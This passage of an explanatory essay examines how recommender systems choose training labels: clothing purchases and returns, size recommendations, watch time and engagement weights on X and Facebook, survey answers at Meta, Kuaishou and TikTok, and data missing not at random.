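ECAD and TESLA both treat a purchase as one thing that the shopper either keeps or doesn't. Clothing orders are often messier. Zalando encourages customers to order several items, try them on at home and pay only for what they keep, so a return may be the normal end of a successful order. What the log makes of such an order depends on whether the shop sets its labels per order, per item or per size:

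| What the shopper did | Per order | Per item | Per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a shirt, returned trousers | 1, as something was kept | shirt 1, trousers 0 | the same, for the sizes ordered |
| Ordered a dress in sizes 38 and 40, kept the 40 | 1 | dress 1 | 38: 0, 40: 1 |
| Exchanged boots in size 41 for a 42 | 0, then 1 | boots 1 | 41: 0, 42: 1 |
| Kept two of five items in a try-at-home box | 1 | two 1s, three 0s | the same, for the sizes sent |

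If a shopper keeps a shirt but returns the trousers ordered with it, a label for the whole order counts the trousers as a success too. A shop could instead use the share of the order's value that the shopper kept, but if the shirt cost €30 and the trousers €90, both would get 0.25, and the shirt would score lower because the trousers were returned. The British fashion shop Asos has used an even broader label. *Customer Lifetime Value Prediction Using Embeddings* (2017) describes a model that predicts each customer's spending over a year, minus returns. This suits forecasting what a customer is worth to Asos, but the label doesn't show which products disappointed which customers.

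Item labels fit a product recommender better, provided the shop has a rule for duplicates. Suppose 100 people buy a dress. Sixty order one size, and ten of them return it. The other 40 order two sizes and keep one. The shop sends out 140 dresses and gets 50 back, a return rate of 36%, but 90 of the 100 buyers keep a dress. Using the 36% in the net conversion formula would therefore score the dress too low. It could also penalise products that sell mainly in cities, because KPMG (2025) found that deliberate double orders are more common there than in the countryside.

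A shop that stores an exchange as two separate orders can record a good recommendation as a failure. If a shopper exchanges recommended boots in size 41 for a 42, the boots get a 0 when the first pair comes back, and the shop may not credit the second order to the recommendation because the shopper went straight to the product page. Some systems avoid this by modelling exchanges explicitly. *A Review of Modern Fashion Recommender Systems* (2022) mentions size models that cover keeping, returning and exchanging an article. But an exchange also requires stock, and *Tailor* (2024), which describes size recommendations for a luxury marketplace, notes that one wrong order can use up the last piece in a size. If the size 42 has sold out, a shopper who loved the boots leaves the same record as one who hated them, unless the shop asks for a reason.

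Size labels train a model to predict which size fits each shopper. They provide little information about whether a shopper would prefer boots or sandals, so a shop needs both size labels and item labels.

Companies that sell try-at-home boxes expect returns. The American company Stitch Fix sends five items, chosen with the help of stylists, and the client keeps some and returns the rest. Three returns out of five would be a poor result for an ordinary order but may be a good one for a box. A client may also return a good white shirt because another in the same box was better. INFORMS's *Data Science, but Make it Fashion* (2022) describes some new items at Stitch Fix that clients kept returning. A data scientist there suspected that the company was sending them to the wrong type of client. If so, the return rates reflected the matching as much as the clothes, and a model that used those rates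 to judge the items would have ranked them too low for the clients they suited.

### Why the item came back

A return label normally means "this person did not want this product". Farber, Novgorodov and Guy (2024), in *Learning Reasons for Product Returns on E-Commerce*, counted the reasons that customers of a large, mostly American platform gave for about 309,000 returns. Grouping the 13 available answers by what they are evidence about gives this picture:

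| Reason given | Share of returns | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Too small or too large | 36.4% | the size |
| Disappointing quality, inaccurate description, incompatible | 20.1% | the product or its page |
| No longer needed, bought by mistake, cheaper elsewhere | 18.8% | the shopper's situation or the price |
| Defective, damaged or wrong item | 13.7% | the seller or the carrier |
| Disliked the style or colour | 10.9% | the shopper's taste |

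Only about one return in nine is plainly a matter of taste. A return because the courier crushed a lamp shouldn't train the model to predict that the buyer dislikes lamps. When a jacket is returned because it was too small, the buyer may have wanted that exact jacket in a larger size, so the label of 0 should apply to the size and not to the jacket.

Customers' reasons for returning purchases differ a great deal between departments. Farber and colleagues compared departments on five common reasons: wrong size, disappointing quality, no longer needed, inaccurate description and defects. Among returns made for one of these five reasons, wrong size accounts for 78% in clothing but less than 10% in electronics, where defects are the most common reason at 33%. A shop that applies one rule to all returns will therefore misinterpret them more in some departments than in others. The stated reasons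 are also noisy, as Farber and colleagues found that some customers wrote a comment that did not match the reason they had ticked.

Predicting why a purchase will be returned is much harder than predicting whether it will be. In a sample where half of the purchases were returned, Farber and colleagues' model was right 88% of the time about whether a purchase would come back, with an AUC of 0.942. It picked the correct reason 35% of the time from a list of 13. With the list cut to five, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "wrong size". For clothing, its accuracy was 79.0%, barely above the 78.1% from always answering "wrong size".

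The AUC of 0.942 is far above the 0.68 that ECAD achieved for refunds. Half of the sample was made up of returns, but AUC does not depend on the proportion of positives, so the two sets of cases must differ in other ways. *A Dataset for Learning Graph Representations to Predict Customer Returns in Fashion* (McGowan, Patel and colleagues, 2023) reports an F1 score of 0.792 on data from Asos for a model of the network linking customers and products. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the returns with few false alarms.

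In the 2023 thesis *Product Returns Management in Online Retail*, Ibragimov found that shoppers at a European clothing retailer were less likely to return an item if they had used search filters, looked at several colours, spent more time or bought the last item they viewed. Ibragimov then used a joint model of searching, buying and returning to choose the order in which the shop displays its products. The study of product images predicts an item's return rate before the item goes on sale. It estimates that the retailer could raise its profit by 8.3% by using these predictions to decide what to stock. But if the retailer doesn't stock an item, nobody can buy it there, including any minority of buyers who would have kept it.

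### Size advice and its effect on returns

Since so many clothing returns are about size, several shops advise customers on it. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Size Recommendation in Fashion* (2019) describes a Zalando model that suggests a size to each customer based on the sizes they have bought and returned. Nestler and colleagues tested this kind of advice on shoes and then on clothes, with more than 300,000 customers per group. The conversion rate and the revenue per visit both rose by 2.1%, which would look like a clear success to a shop that measured only purchases, but size-related returns did not fall significantly.

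SizeFlags, the alternative that Nestler and colleagues describe, warns everybody that an item runs small or large. It compares the item's size-related return rate with the average for its category, and flags the item if its rate is at least one standard deviation above the average and very unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 8 points. Four "too small" returns from ten orders is a 40% rate, but an item with ordinary sizing would get exactly four about 9% of the time. Forty returns from 100 orders is also a 40% rate, but the probability that an item with ordinary sizing would get exactly forty is about two in a million.

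In live tests in 2017, an early version reduced size-related returns of shoes by 3.8%. For clothes, returns fell by 4.3% for items flagged "too small" and by 6.6% for items flagged "too big". But in the shoe test, orders of two or more sizes of the same shoe rose by 11.1% after a "too small" flag and by 19.0% after a "too big" flag. Unless customers keep every pair, each of these orders produces a return, so total returns may have fallen by less than the size-related figure suggests.

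Flagging an item requires data on returns, which arrive late, often when the item has nearly sold out. Nestler and colleagues therefore added early evidence from photographs and from people who try the clothes on. After Zalando introduced the full system in 14 countries in 2020, the average number of returns needed to flag an item fell by 40%.

Zalando has since added more tools, including one that takes body measurements from phone pictures. Zalando (2026) reports that together they prevented 8% of size-related returns in 2025, and its page on returns gives 9% for 2026. The company also says that size and fit cause up to half of the returns in European online fashion. If that holds for its own customers, who return half of what they order, the tools prevent about two returns for every 100 items ordered. A virtual fitting room may prevent more returns. It cut return rates by up to 40% in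 pilots, though that was the best result rather than the average.

### Shoppers whom the sizes fit badly

Return labels could help people who struggle to find clothes that fit, by steering them away from the brands that fit them worst. They could also narrow what these people see. Consider a shopper who returns 60% of the jeans she buys, where most people return 30%:

| | Purchases per click | Kept by most shoppers | Kept by this shopper |
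|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans | 10% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Scarf | 6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

With a purchase label she sees jeans first, like everyone else, but a net conversion label that accounts for her history moves the scarf ahead. That saves her some returns but makes the list worse if she came for jeans. If she then buys fewer jeans, the shop also collects less data on which ones would fit her. A shopper who returns everything equally often would see the same order under both labels, because every item's score would be multiplied by the same factor.

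Labelling each size separately, with reasons for returns, could help the model find jeans that do fit. This requires enough data from people of similar build, which may be scarce. In *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations*, Wan, Ni and colleagues (2019) studied reviews from the American women's clothing site ModCloth. Shoppers who usually bought plus sizes wrote about 20% of the reviews for which a size group was known. They reported a good fit less often than other shoppers, although every product came in the full range of sizes. Standard recommenders tended to predict ratings best for the combinations of shopper and product that were most common in the data. The study used ratings rather than returns and draws no conclusions about causes, so it identifies a setting where a return label could do harm without showing that it does.

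*ViBE* (2019) criticised the image-based clothing recommenders of its time for ignoring body shape and learning largely from pictures of slender people. Zalando's early size warnings depended partly on testers with what Nestler and colleagues called "relatively standard body sizes".

Averages can also hide a bad fit. Suppose 5% of the people who buy a particular style of trousers are very tall. If 90% of them and 15% of the other buyers return the trousers as too small, the overall return rate is just under 19%. SizeFlags would raise no warning in a category with an average of 20%. Personal measurements might catch such cases, but the effects Zalando reports are averages over all customers.

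Some shops also act on returns outside the recommender. According to the British consumer organisation Which?, Asos charges customers for returns if they have sent back more than 70% of the value of their orders over 12 months. Someone who orders every product in three sizes and keeps one of each sends back 67%. If one product in five fits in none of the three sizes, the figure rises to 73%. Asos has also closed some customers' accounts over returns. The BBC's *'A slap in the face'* quotes one of these customers, the broadcaster Tskenya-Sarah Frazer, who described herself as plus-size and tall when she started a petition against such penalties. Rules like these can also distort the labels, because a customer who faces a fee may keep clothes that don't fit, and the log will record the purchase as a success.

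No published experiment appears to have compared what a recommender shows people of different builds when trained on purchase labels and when trained on return labels. Such an experiment would need to measure the range and type of clothes shown as well as the return rate, because a shop can reduce a shopper's returns by no longer showing her jeans.

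## Watch time, reactions and survey answers as labels

Social networks and free video services have no equivalent of a shop's record of whether a customer bought an item and kept it. Their owners want people to stay entertained, because they then use the service more and see more advertisements, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that this goal is too broad to help decide which post to show next. Companies therefore train their systems on things they can measure, such as how many seconds a video played, which buttons people pressed and, for a small share of videos, how people answered survey questions.

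### Seconds watched

Everyone who sees a video watches it for some length of time, while few people press a button, so viewing supplies the most labels. Builders can turn it into a label in several ways, and each way favours some lengths of video over others. Suppose one person enjoys a joke and a song but gives up on an interview:

| | Seconds watched | Share watched | At least 30 seconds | At least half |
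|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-second joke, watched to the end | 12 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 10-minute interview, abandoned after a minute | 60 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 4-minute song, watched for 3 minutes | 180 | 75% | 1 | 1 |

A model trained on seconds watched learns to rank an interview that viewers abandon after more than 30 seconds above a 12-second joke that they watch to the end. Using a 30-second threshold as the label leads to the same mistake, because the joke is too short to reach it. The share of the video watched avoids this mistake but favours short videos, since almost anyone can finish a 12-second clip, including people who were merely slow to swipe.

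A service can reduce both errors by comparing each watch time with the typical watch time for videos of that length. If people typically watch 12-second clips for 8 seconds and ten-minute interviews for 90 seconds, the joke did better than usual and the interview did worse. The service still has to decide how to rank a good joke against a good interview, because they take up very different amounts of a person's time.

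X, formerly Twitter, uses viewing labels alongside many others. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* (2026), the actions that X's ranking model predicted in January 2026 included playing more than half of a video and lingering on a post, as well as liking, replying, sharing, following, blocking and reporting.

### Weights for likes, replies and reports

Like LinkedIn, X combines its predictions in a weighted sum. In August 2026 it published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reports these among others:

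| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send privately | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular reader will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X's engineers added a note explaining this the next day, after some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score noticeably. For example, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 to a post's score, and a 0.004% chance of a report subtracts about 0.009.

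The large weight on replies matters more in practice. Suppose the model makes these predictions for a friend's holiday photo and for a provocative remark, which it considers for two different readers:

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.032 |
| Provocative remark, first reader | 3% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.122 |
| Provocative remark, second reader | 3% | 3% | 0.4% | −0.008 |

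The first reader sees the remark well above the photo, despite being less than a third as likely to like the remark. The formula gives a reply the same credit whether it is a thank-you or an insult. The second reader is spared the remark because their predicted chance of pressing "not interested" is 0.3 percentage points higher. This protects people who use that button, but someone who argues with strangers every evening and never presses it will be shown more arguments.

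Time spent on a post also counts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, lists a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. If the predictions enter the formula as plain seconds, a post expected to hold someone for half a minute gains 0.12 from viewing time, more than twice what the holiday photo gains from its 10% chance of a like. That would give long videos an advantage in the feed. Twitter's formula in 2023 apparently ignored how long people paused on a tweet while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* approved of this because people can't help staring at some trashy posts that they would never share.

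The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, the user Mick reports that the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved in steps from −43.2 to −55.72. People who post also adapt to the weights by asking for replies. In November X added labels for posts designed to draw replies, shares or clicks, and it describes the reply label as denying such posts credit for predicted replies. Mick found most of this system switched on but could not confirm the last step, withholding that credit, which is missing from the public code.

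Twitter and Facebook have both weighted conversation much more heavily than likes. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the author answered counted 75 times as much as a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In 2018, Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction such as love or anger five, and a substantial comment 30, according to leaked documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. The Washington Post reported from the same leak that Facebook's researchers found misinformation and low-quality news unusually often in posts that drew angry reactions. Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

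Engineers can also let a model learn how to combine the predictions, but it then has to learn from conflicting signals. For example, a person may watch one video longer but be more likely to share another. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training at Kuaishou relied too heavily on pairs of videos that every signal ranks the same way. These pairs are easy, and the model learns little from them about how to rank videos when the signals disagree.

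Their model gives each video a score μ and an uncertainty σ², which is larger for videos whose rank differs a lot from one signal to another. The probability that video *i* belongs above video *j* is

Φ((μ*ᵢ* − μ*ⱼ*) ÷ √(σ*ᵢ*² + σ*ⱼ*²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *i* scores one point higher, the probability is 84% when the two uncertainties add up to 1, and 69% when they add up to 4. Training then gives the uncertain pairs more weight. Shao and colleagues report gains in live tests and closer agreement with what users say in questionnaires. Extra practice on conflicting pairs cannot by itself reveal which signal was right, though, since the method trains on behaviour alone.

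### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured how ranking by engagement changed people's feeds. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected and temporarily hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for each person. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

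Only the order of the tweets was random. Because every participant judged both timelines, differences between two groups of people can't explain the results, but the study also can't show how using one timeline for months would affect someone.

| Rating | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
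| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents (political tweets) | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side (political tweets) | +0.08 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in Twitter's ranking angrier than 68% of the tweets in the other timeline. The differences for hostility and partisanship are about half as large. Readers might have misjudged the tweet writers' feelings, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and got broadly the same pattern. Readers themselves reported feeling more of all four emotions, including happiness, with Twitter's ranking. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave readers happier and less angry, since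 a company wants people to come back.

Twitter's ranking could draw on tweets from strangers, while the comparison timeline held only tweets from accounts that people had chosen to follow. The ranked feed may therefore have been angrier partly because of the retrieval step rather than the weights.

The study asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like the one in front of them, which was its most useful question for choosing a label. They did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with that ranking than with the newest tweets first. Economists call what people choose their revealed preference and what they say they want their stated preference, and the two seem to have differed on political tweets.

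Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each participant from the collected tweets that the person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. It may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the person's own views, so asking people what they value may not make feeds less divided. Nobody has used this timeline live. The researchers chose from about 20 tweets whose ratings they already had, whereas a working system would have to predict the ratings of thousands of tweets that the person has never seen.

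More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found evidence of the same kind of mismatch on X. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, they labelled the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and compared the values the ranking amplified with those the users said they held. They attribute the misalignment to tensions in engagement itself. If they are right, predicting engagement better would not remove it.

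### Asking viewers of Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a survey model for Reels, Facebook's short-video service. Every day the company picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who received the survey and who ignored it, then reduces each answer to yes or no.

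A few thousand survey answers a day are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. Meta therefore leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small extra layer, which takes as input the main model's predictions and some facts about the user and the video. Suppose the main model predicts that someone will probably watch a clip to the end but will almost certainly not like, share or comment on it. The extra layer learns from the survey how often people say that clips with similar predictions match their interests. It only has to learn how to combine the existing predictions, which takes much less data than learning to make them for every user.

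Meta compared the new model with its earlier interest heuristics, which were rules for guessing from behaviour whether a video matched someone's interests:

| | Earlier heuristics | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct guesses among all videos | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: real matches among the predicted matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

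The 48.3% figure applies to those heuristics as a whole, not to watch time alone, and it doesn't mean that people dislike half of what they watch.

The three figures in each column also imply that about 39% of the videos matched the viewer's interests, or some 393 in every 1,000. Per 1,000 videos, the heuristics picked out about 369, of which 178 were real matches, and the survey model picked out about 411, of which 260 were. Choosing videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, so the heuristics were not much better than chance. A rule that always answered "no match" would have been more accurate than the heuristics, at 61%. The survey model is clearly better than the heuristics, but more than a third of its predicted matches are wrong.

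In a live test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The model was trained to raise the ratings, so the increase in engagement is the more independent result. Meta also reports better user retention but gives no figure for it.

A high survey score moves a video up slightly in the final ranking, and a low score moves it down slightly. Meta also uses the scores earlier, to decide which videos to retrieve, so videos that match a person's interests are more likely to reach the ranking model. Meta says people now see more niche videos and fewer generally popular ones.

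### Few answers, from some people

Survey answers can be much scarcer than watch times. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). A million views therefore yield a million watch times but only about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers.

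If a model trains on viewing times and survey answers together, the answers have little effect. The paper's method, EASQ, therefore uses behaviour to update the main model, and uses the answers to update only a small set of added parameters and a separate branch that predicts satisfaction. The main model can use the added parameters but cannot overwrite them. A further training step takes pairs of videos that satisfied a user to different degrees and adjusts the main model towards scoring the more satisfying one higher. The technique comes from chatbot training, where people compare two replies and say which they prefer.

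In seven-day live tests in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. These effects are small, but the company considers them worthwhile on a platform of this size.

Kuaishou shows the questionnaire only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, because Li, He and colleagues want answers from people who have seen enough to judge. But someone who swipes away in disgust after two seconds is never asked. Reweighting the survey data can't correct for cases that had no chance of being included, so the model has to learn about them from behaviour alone.

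Reweighting can help with people who see a survey but rarely answer it. Yu and colleagues trained a model on all of TikTok's surveys together to predict who will answer. The model relies heavily on how many surveys a person has completed before, and TikTok uses its predictions as propensities when weighting the answers.

TikTok uses the surveys mainly to find videos that people don't want. One survey asks whether they liked a video. Another asks whether it is suitable for the app. People who answer no or "only for 18+" can choose a reason, such as that it is sexual, violent or disgusting. The model predicts the chance of each answer, and the ranking score includes these predictions, with their own weights, alongside the predictions for likes and follows.

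The correction made the model much better at ranking cases among reluctant respondents, but its predicted rates remained poor. In the quarter of cases with the lowest predicted chance of an answer, the uncorrected model underestimated the rate of complaints about sexual content by 74% on average. The corrected model still underestimated it by 46%. A ranking formula that multiplies such predictions by a fixed weight will therefore still give these people's objections too little weight.

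A model can score well across all users by learning which people complain about everything, but that doesn't help it choose a video for any one of them. Hardly anyone answers enough surveys to check how well the model orders videos for a single person, so Yu and colleagues used likes, shares, dislikes and reports for this test instead. With an improved version of the model, the correction raised the average AUC within users for satisfaction from 0.712 to 0.717. This gain is far smaller than the one among reluctant respondents, and it was measured using the kind of behaviour that surveys are supposed to improve on.

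The live results are more encouraging. In the surveys, complaints about unsuitable videos fell by 3.53% and complaints about sexual content by 1.44%. When Yu and colleagues also reweighted the answers in the test, the fall in complaints about sexual content was 3.9%, which suggests that people less likely to answer surveys gained the most. After the full system launched, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Anyone can report a video without being surveyed, so the fall in reports doesn't depend on whether the model correctly predicts who answers surveys.

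### The wording of the question

A company that uses survey answers as labels still has to choose which question to ask. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions at Meta between December 2024 and January 2025, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. The surveys appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones that people had skipped. The researchers weighted the answers so that respondents resembled other users in age, region, activity and time on the platform.

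They then tested whether an answer helped to predict if the person would come back and watch videos the next day. The baseline model already knew what each person had done that day and over the past 28 days:

| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
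| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| A question about how likely the person was to come back for similar posts | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. It helped most with people the platform had little data on, and these are the people a company most needs help with.

The other two questions can still measure something important. Someone may find a video well worth ten minutes and have no need to return tomorrow. Meta's Reels survey model also uses the question about interests, and Meta says the model improved retention. The two findings are compatible because an answer can fail to predict who returns even if a feed that uses many such answers gives people more reason to return. The answer about returning may also partly reflect a person's habit rather than the video. Someone with a strong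 habit might answer "very likely" after almost any video, and the baseline may not capture all of that habit.

The live test was less impressive than the predictions. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and video, then boosted videos with a predicted chance above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. That would be about 300,000 more sessions a day on a service with a billion, but the true effect could be close to zero. The content measures improved more clearly, with reported content falling by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

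Getting viewers to return is mainly the company's goal. A viewer can expect to come back to a feed every night and wish they wouldn't, and a model trained on whether viewers expect to return would still count the video as a success. The question "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to what the viewer gets out of it, even though the answers predicted nothing about the next day.

### What people say and what they do later

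Supporters of survey labels argue that behaviour on a feed is often automatic, while answering a question takes at least a moment's thought. People stop to watch a fight without wanting to see more fights, but a system trained on watch time will keep showing them fights. The Twitter audit gives this argument some support, since people were shown angrier political tweets that they did not prefer.

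But answering a survey is also behavior at a particular moment, with its own distortions. Yu and colleagues warn that some people tick answers at random. Others may describe the person they would like to be. If someone asks for documentaries and then skips every one at eleven at night, the request and the skips conflict, and it isn't obvious that the request should count for more. Controls that let users describe their interests in words have the same problem.

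When behaviour and survey answers disagree, one way to choose between them would be to check which of them people stand by later. The published experiments don't test this. Meta and Kuaishou added survey predictions to systems that still relied mainly on behaviour, and both satisfaction and engagement rose. A company can therefore use some survey data without losing viewers, but these results are little evidence about cases where the two conflict. Companies also have less reason to launch or publish a change that makes people happier but cuts their viewing time. The stated-preference timeline in the Twitter audit ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, but it included only tweets they had already read.

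Each survey question also covers only one video. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure, and the Reels and Kuaishou surveys share it. A person could truthfully answer that each of sixty one-minute videos was worth watching and still regret spending an hour on them.

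## Items people were never shown

Purchases, watch times and survey answers all describe items that the recommender showed to somebody. Even a heavy user sees only a tiny part of a large collection, so most pairs of a person and an item have no such data. If a shop's log has no record of a shopper buying a particular lamp, she may have seen it and decided against it, or she may never have seen it.

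*Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) treats an interaction as two steps, in which the person first sees the item and then decides:

chance of a recorded purchase = chance of seeing the item × chance of buying it once seen

Many logs record what people bought but not what they were shown, so a low purchase rate can result from few people seeing the item or from few people wanting it. Libraries have the same problem. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) argues that a library can't conclude that nobody wants an ebook in a large academic collection just because nobody has opened it.

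*On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of how much missing outcomes can change a click rate. Two users and three items make six user-item pairs. The log has outcomes for three of them, two clicks and one non-click, so the observed click rate is 67%. The true rate across all six pairs could be as low as 33%, if the users would have clicked in none of the other three, or as high as 83%, if they would have clicked in all of them.

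### Counting missing records as rejections

A model needs negative examples as well as positive ones, so its builders have to decide which missing purchases to count as rejections. Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop. The recommender shows a lamp to 5,000 of them, and 250 buy it. It shows a telescope to 100 people who seem interested in astronomy, and 10 buy it. If all 10,000 saw both products, 400 would buy the lamp and 100 the telescope.

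| | Purchase rate for the lamp | Purchase rate for the telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair without a purchase is a negative | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Only displayed items can be negatives | 5% | 10% |
| True rate if everybody saw both | 4% | 1% |

Counting every missing purchase as a negative makes the telescope's rate a tenth of its true value, because 9,900 people who never saw it are counted as having turned it down. According to *Turning Noise into Value* (2025), one of the first methods to address this gave such negatives a lower weight. If each counts a tenth as much as a purchase, the lamp's rate becomes 20% and the telescope's 1%. The lamp still scores about twenty times as high as the telescope, when it should score four times as high.

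Many builders use only a sample of the missing pairs, to save computing. If they sample evenly, the telescope is chosen as a negative about as often as the lamp, and the error stays the same. They can also try to choose pairs that are more likely to be real rejections. *Towards Reliable Negative Sampling for Recommendation with Implicit Feedback via In-Community Popularity* (2026) uses items that are popular among similar people, presumably because the person is more likely to have seen those and passed them over. However, these may also be the items the person would enjoy most.

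Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct and Weight*, keep the sampling unchanged and modify the loss so that a negative counts for less when the model estimates that the person might like the item. This can correct for some items wrongly treated as negatives, but the estimate is based on the same incomplete log. If nobody similar to a shopper has ever seen a telescope, the log contains little evidence that she would want one. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026), which selects negatives by the evidence for them in the log, warns that its selections should not be interpreted as products a customer dislikes.

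Shops that record which items they displayed can draw negatives only from those items. Some of these negatives are still doubtful, since *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) points out that people ignore items because of inattention or circumstances as well as lack of interest. Digitec Galaxus removes some of the doubt by recording an exposure only when the product comes into view.

The more serious error is in the telescope's 10%. That figure is right for the people who were shown the telescope, but the recommender had picked them because they seemed likely to buy. A model that has data on their interest in astronomy may learn to give the high score only to people like them. It still has no examples of anyone else seeing a telescope, so its score for the other 9,900 people is a guess.

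### Data missing not at random

Statisticians call data missing at random if

P(which values are recorded | all values) = P(which values are recorded | recorded values)

Data are missing at random if, once we account for what the log contains, the missing values have no further influence on what is missing. If they do, the data are missing not at random. Suppose a shop uses people's past purchases, which are in the log, to choose whom to show a telescope. The data are then missing at random, provided the model uses those purchases. But if a shop assistant chooses people after an unrecorded conversation, the gaps depend on what those people want in a way that the log doesn't capture.

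The clearest early evidence about recommenders comes from an experiment at Yahoo in August and September 2006. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment. Users of the company's internet radio service each rated ten songs, drawn at random from a set of 1,000 and presented with 30-second clips. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. The experiment had 35,786 participants, and most of the analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs.

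Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs people had rated of their own accord. A change of mind doesn't explain the gap, because about 1,700 ratings existed in both sets and they agreed well. From 400 of the participants, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a rating was to be in the normal log, depending on its value:

| Stars the person would give | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
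|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the log contains the rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

So a five-star opinion was about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion. If listeners held each of the five opinions equally often, their true average would be 3 stars, but the average in the log would be 4.4.

The participants also said how often they rate the songs they hear. Of those asked about songs they love, 94% said "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. So people seem willing to rate music they hate. The most likely reason the log has so few one-star ratings is that the service adapted to its listeners and rarely played them songs they hated. If so, much of the skew came from what people heard rather than from what they chose to rate.

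Marlin and colleagues then trained two models on about 218,000 normal ratings and tested both on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The first model treated the missing ratings as missing at random, and its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. The second used the five probabilities in the table, and its predictions were off by 0.71 stars. When the researchers made the first model more complex, it fitted the normal ratings better but the random songs slightly worse, so a company that tested it only on its own log would have wrongly concluded that it had improved.

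The second model did well because of the random ratings from those 400 people. When it had to learn the probabilities during training, it did much worse, even when it started from the right values. It tended to treat almost every missing rating as a two. The experiment was also limited to volunteers and to songs that already had at least 500 ratings, so it didn't test little-known music, where the gaps are largest.

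### Shorts in winter

Stitch Fix, whose stylists send clients boxes of clothes, described a similar problem in 2019. Its algorithm ranked the stock for each client, and a stylist then chose what to send. The company could train the algorithm only on items that stylists had sent, so the algorithm learned to estimate the chance that a client would like an item *if a stylist chose to send it*. Zielnicki reports in *Simulacra And Selection* that it gave high scores to shorts in midwinter.

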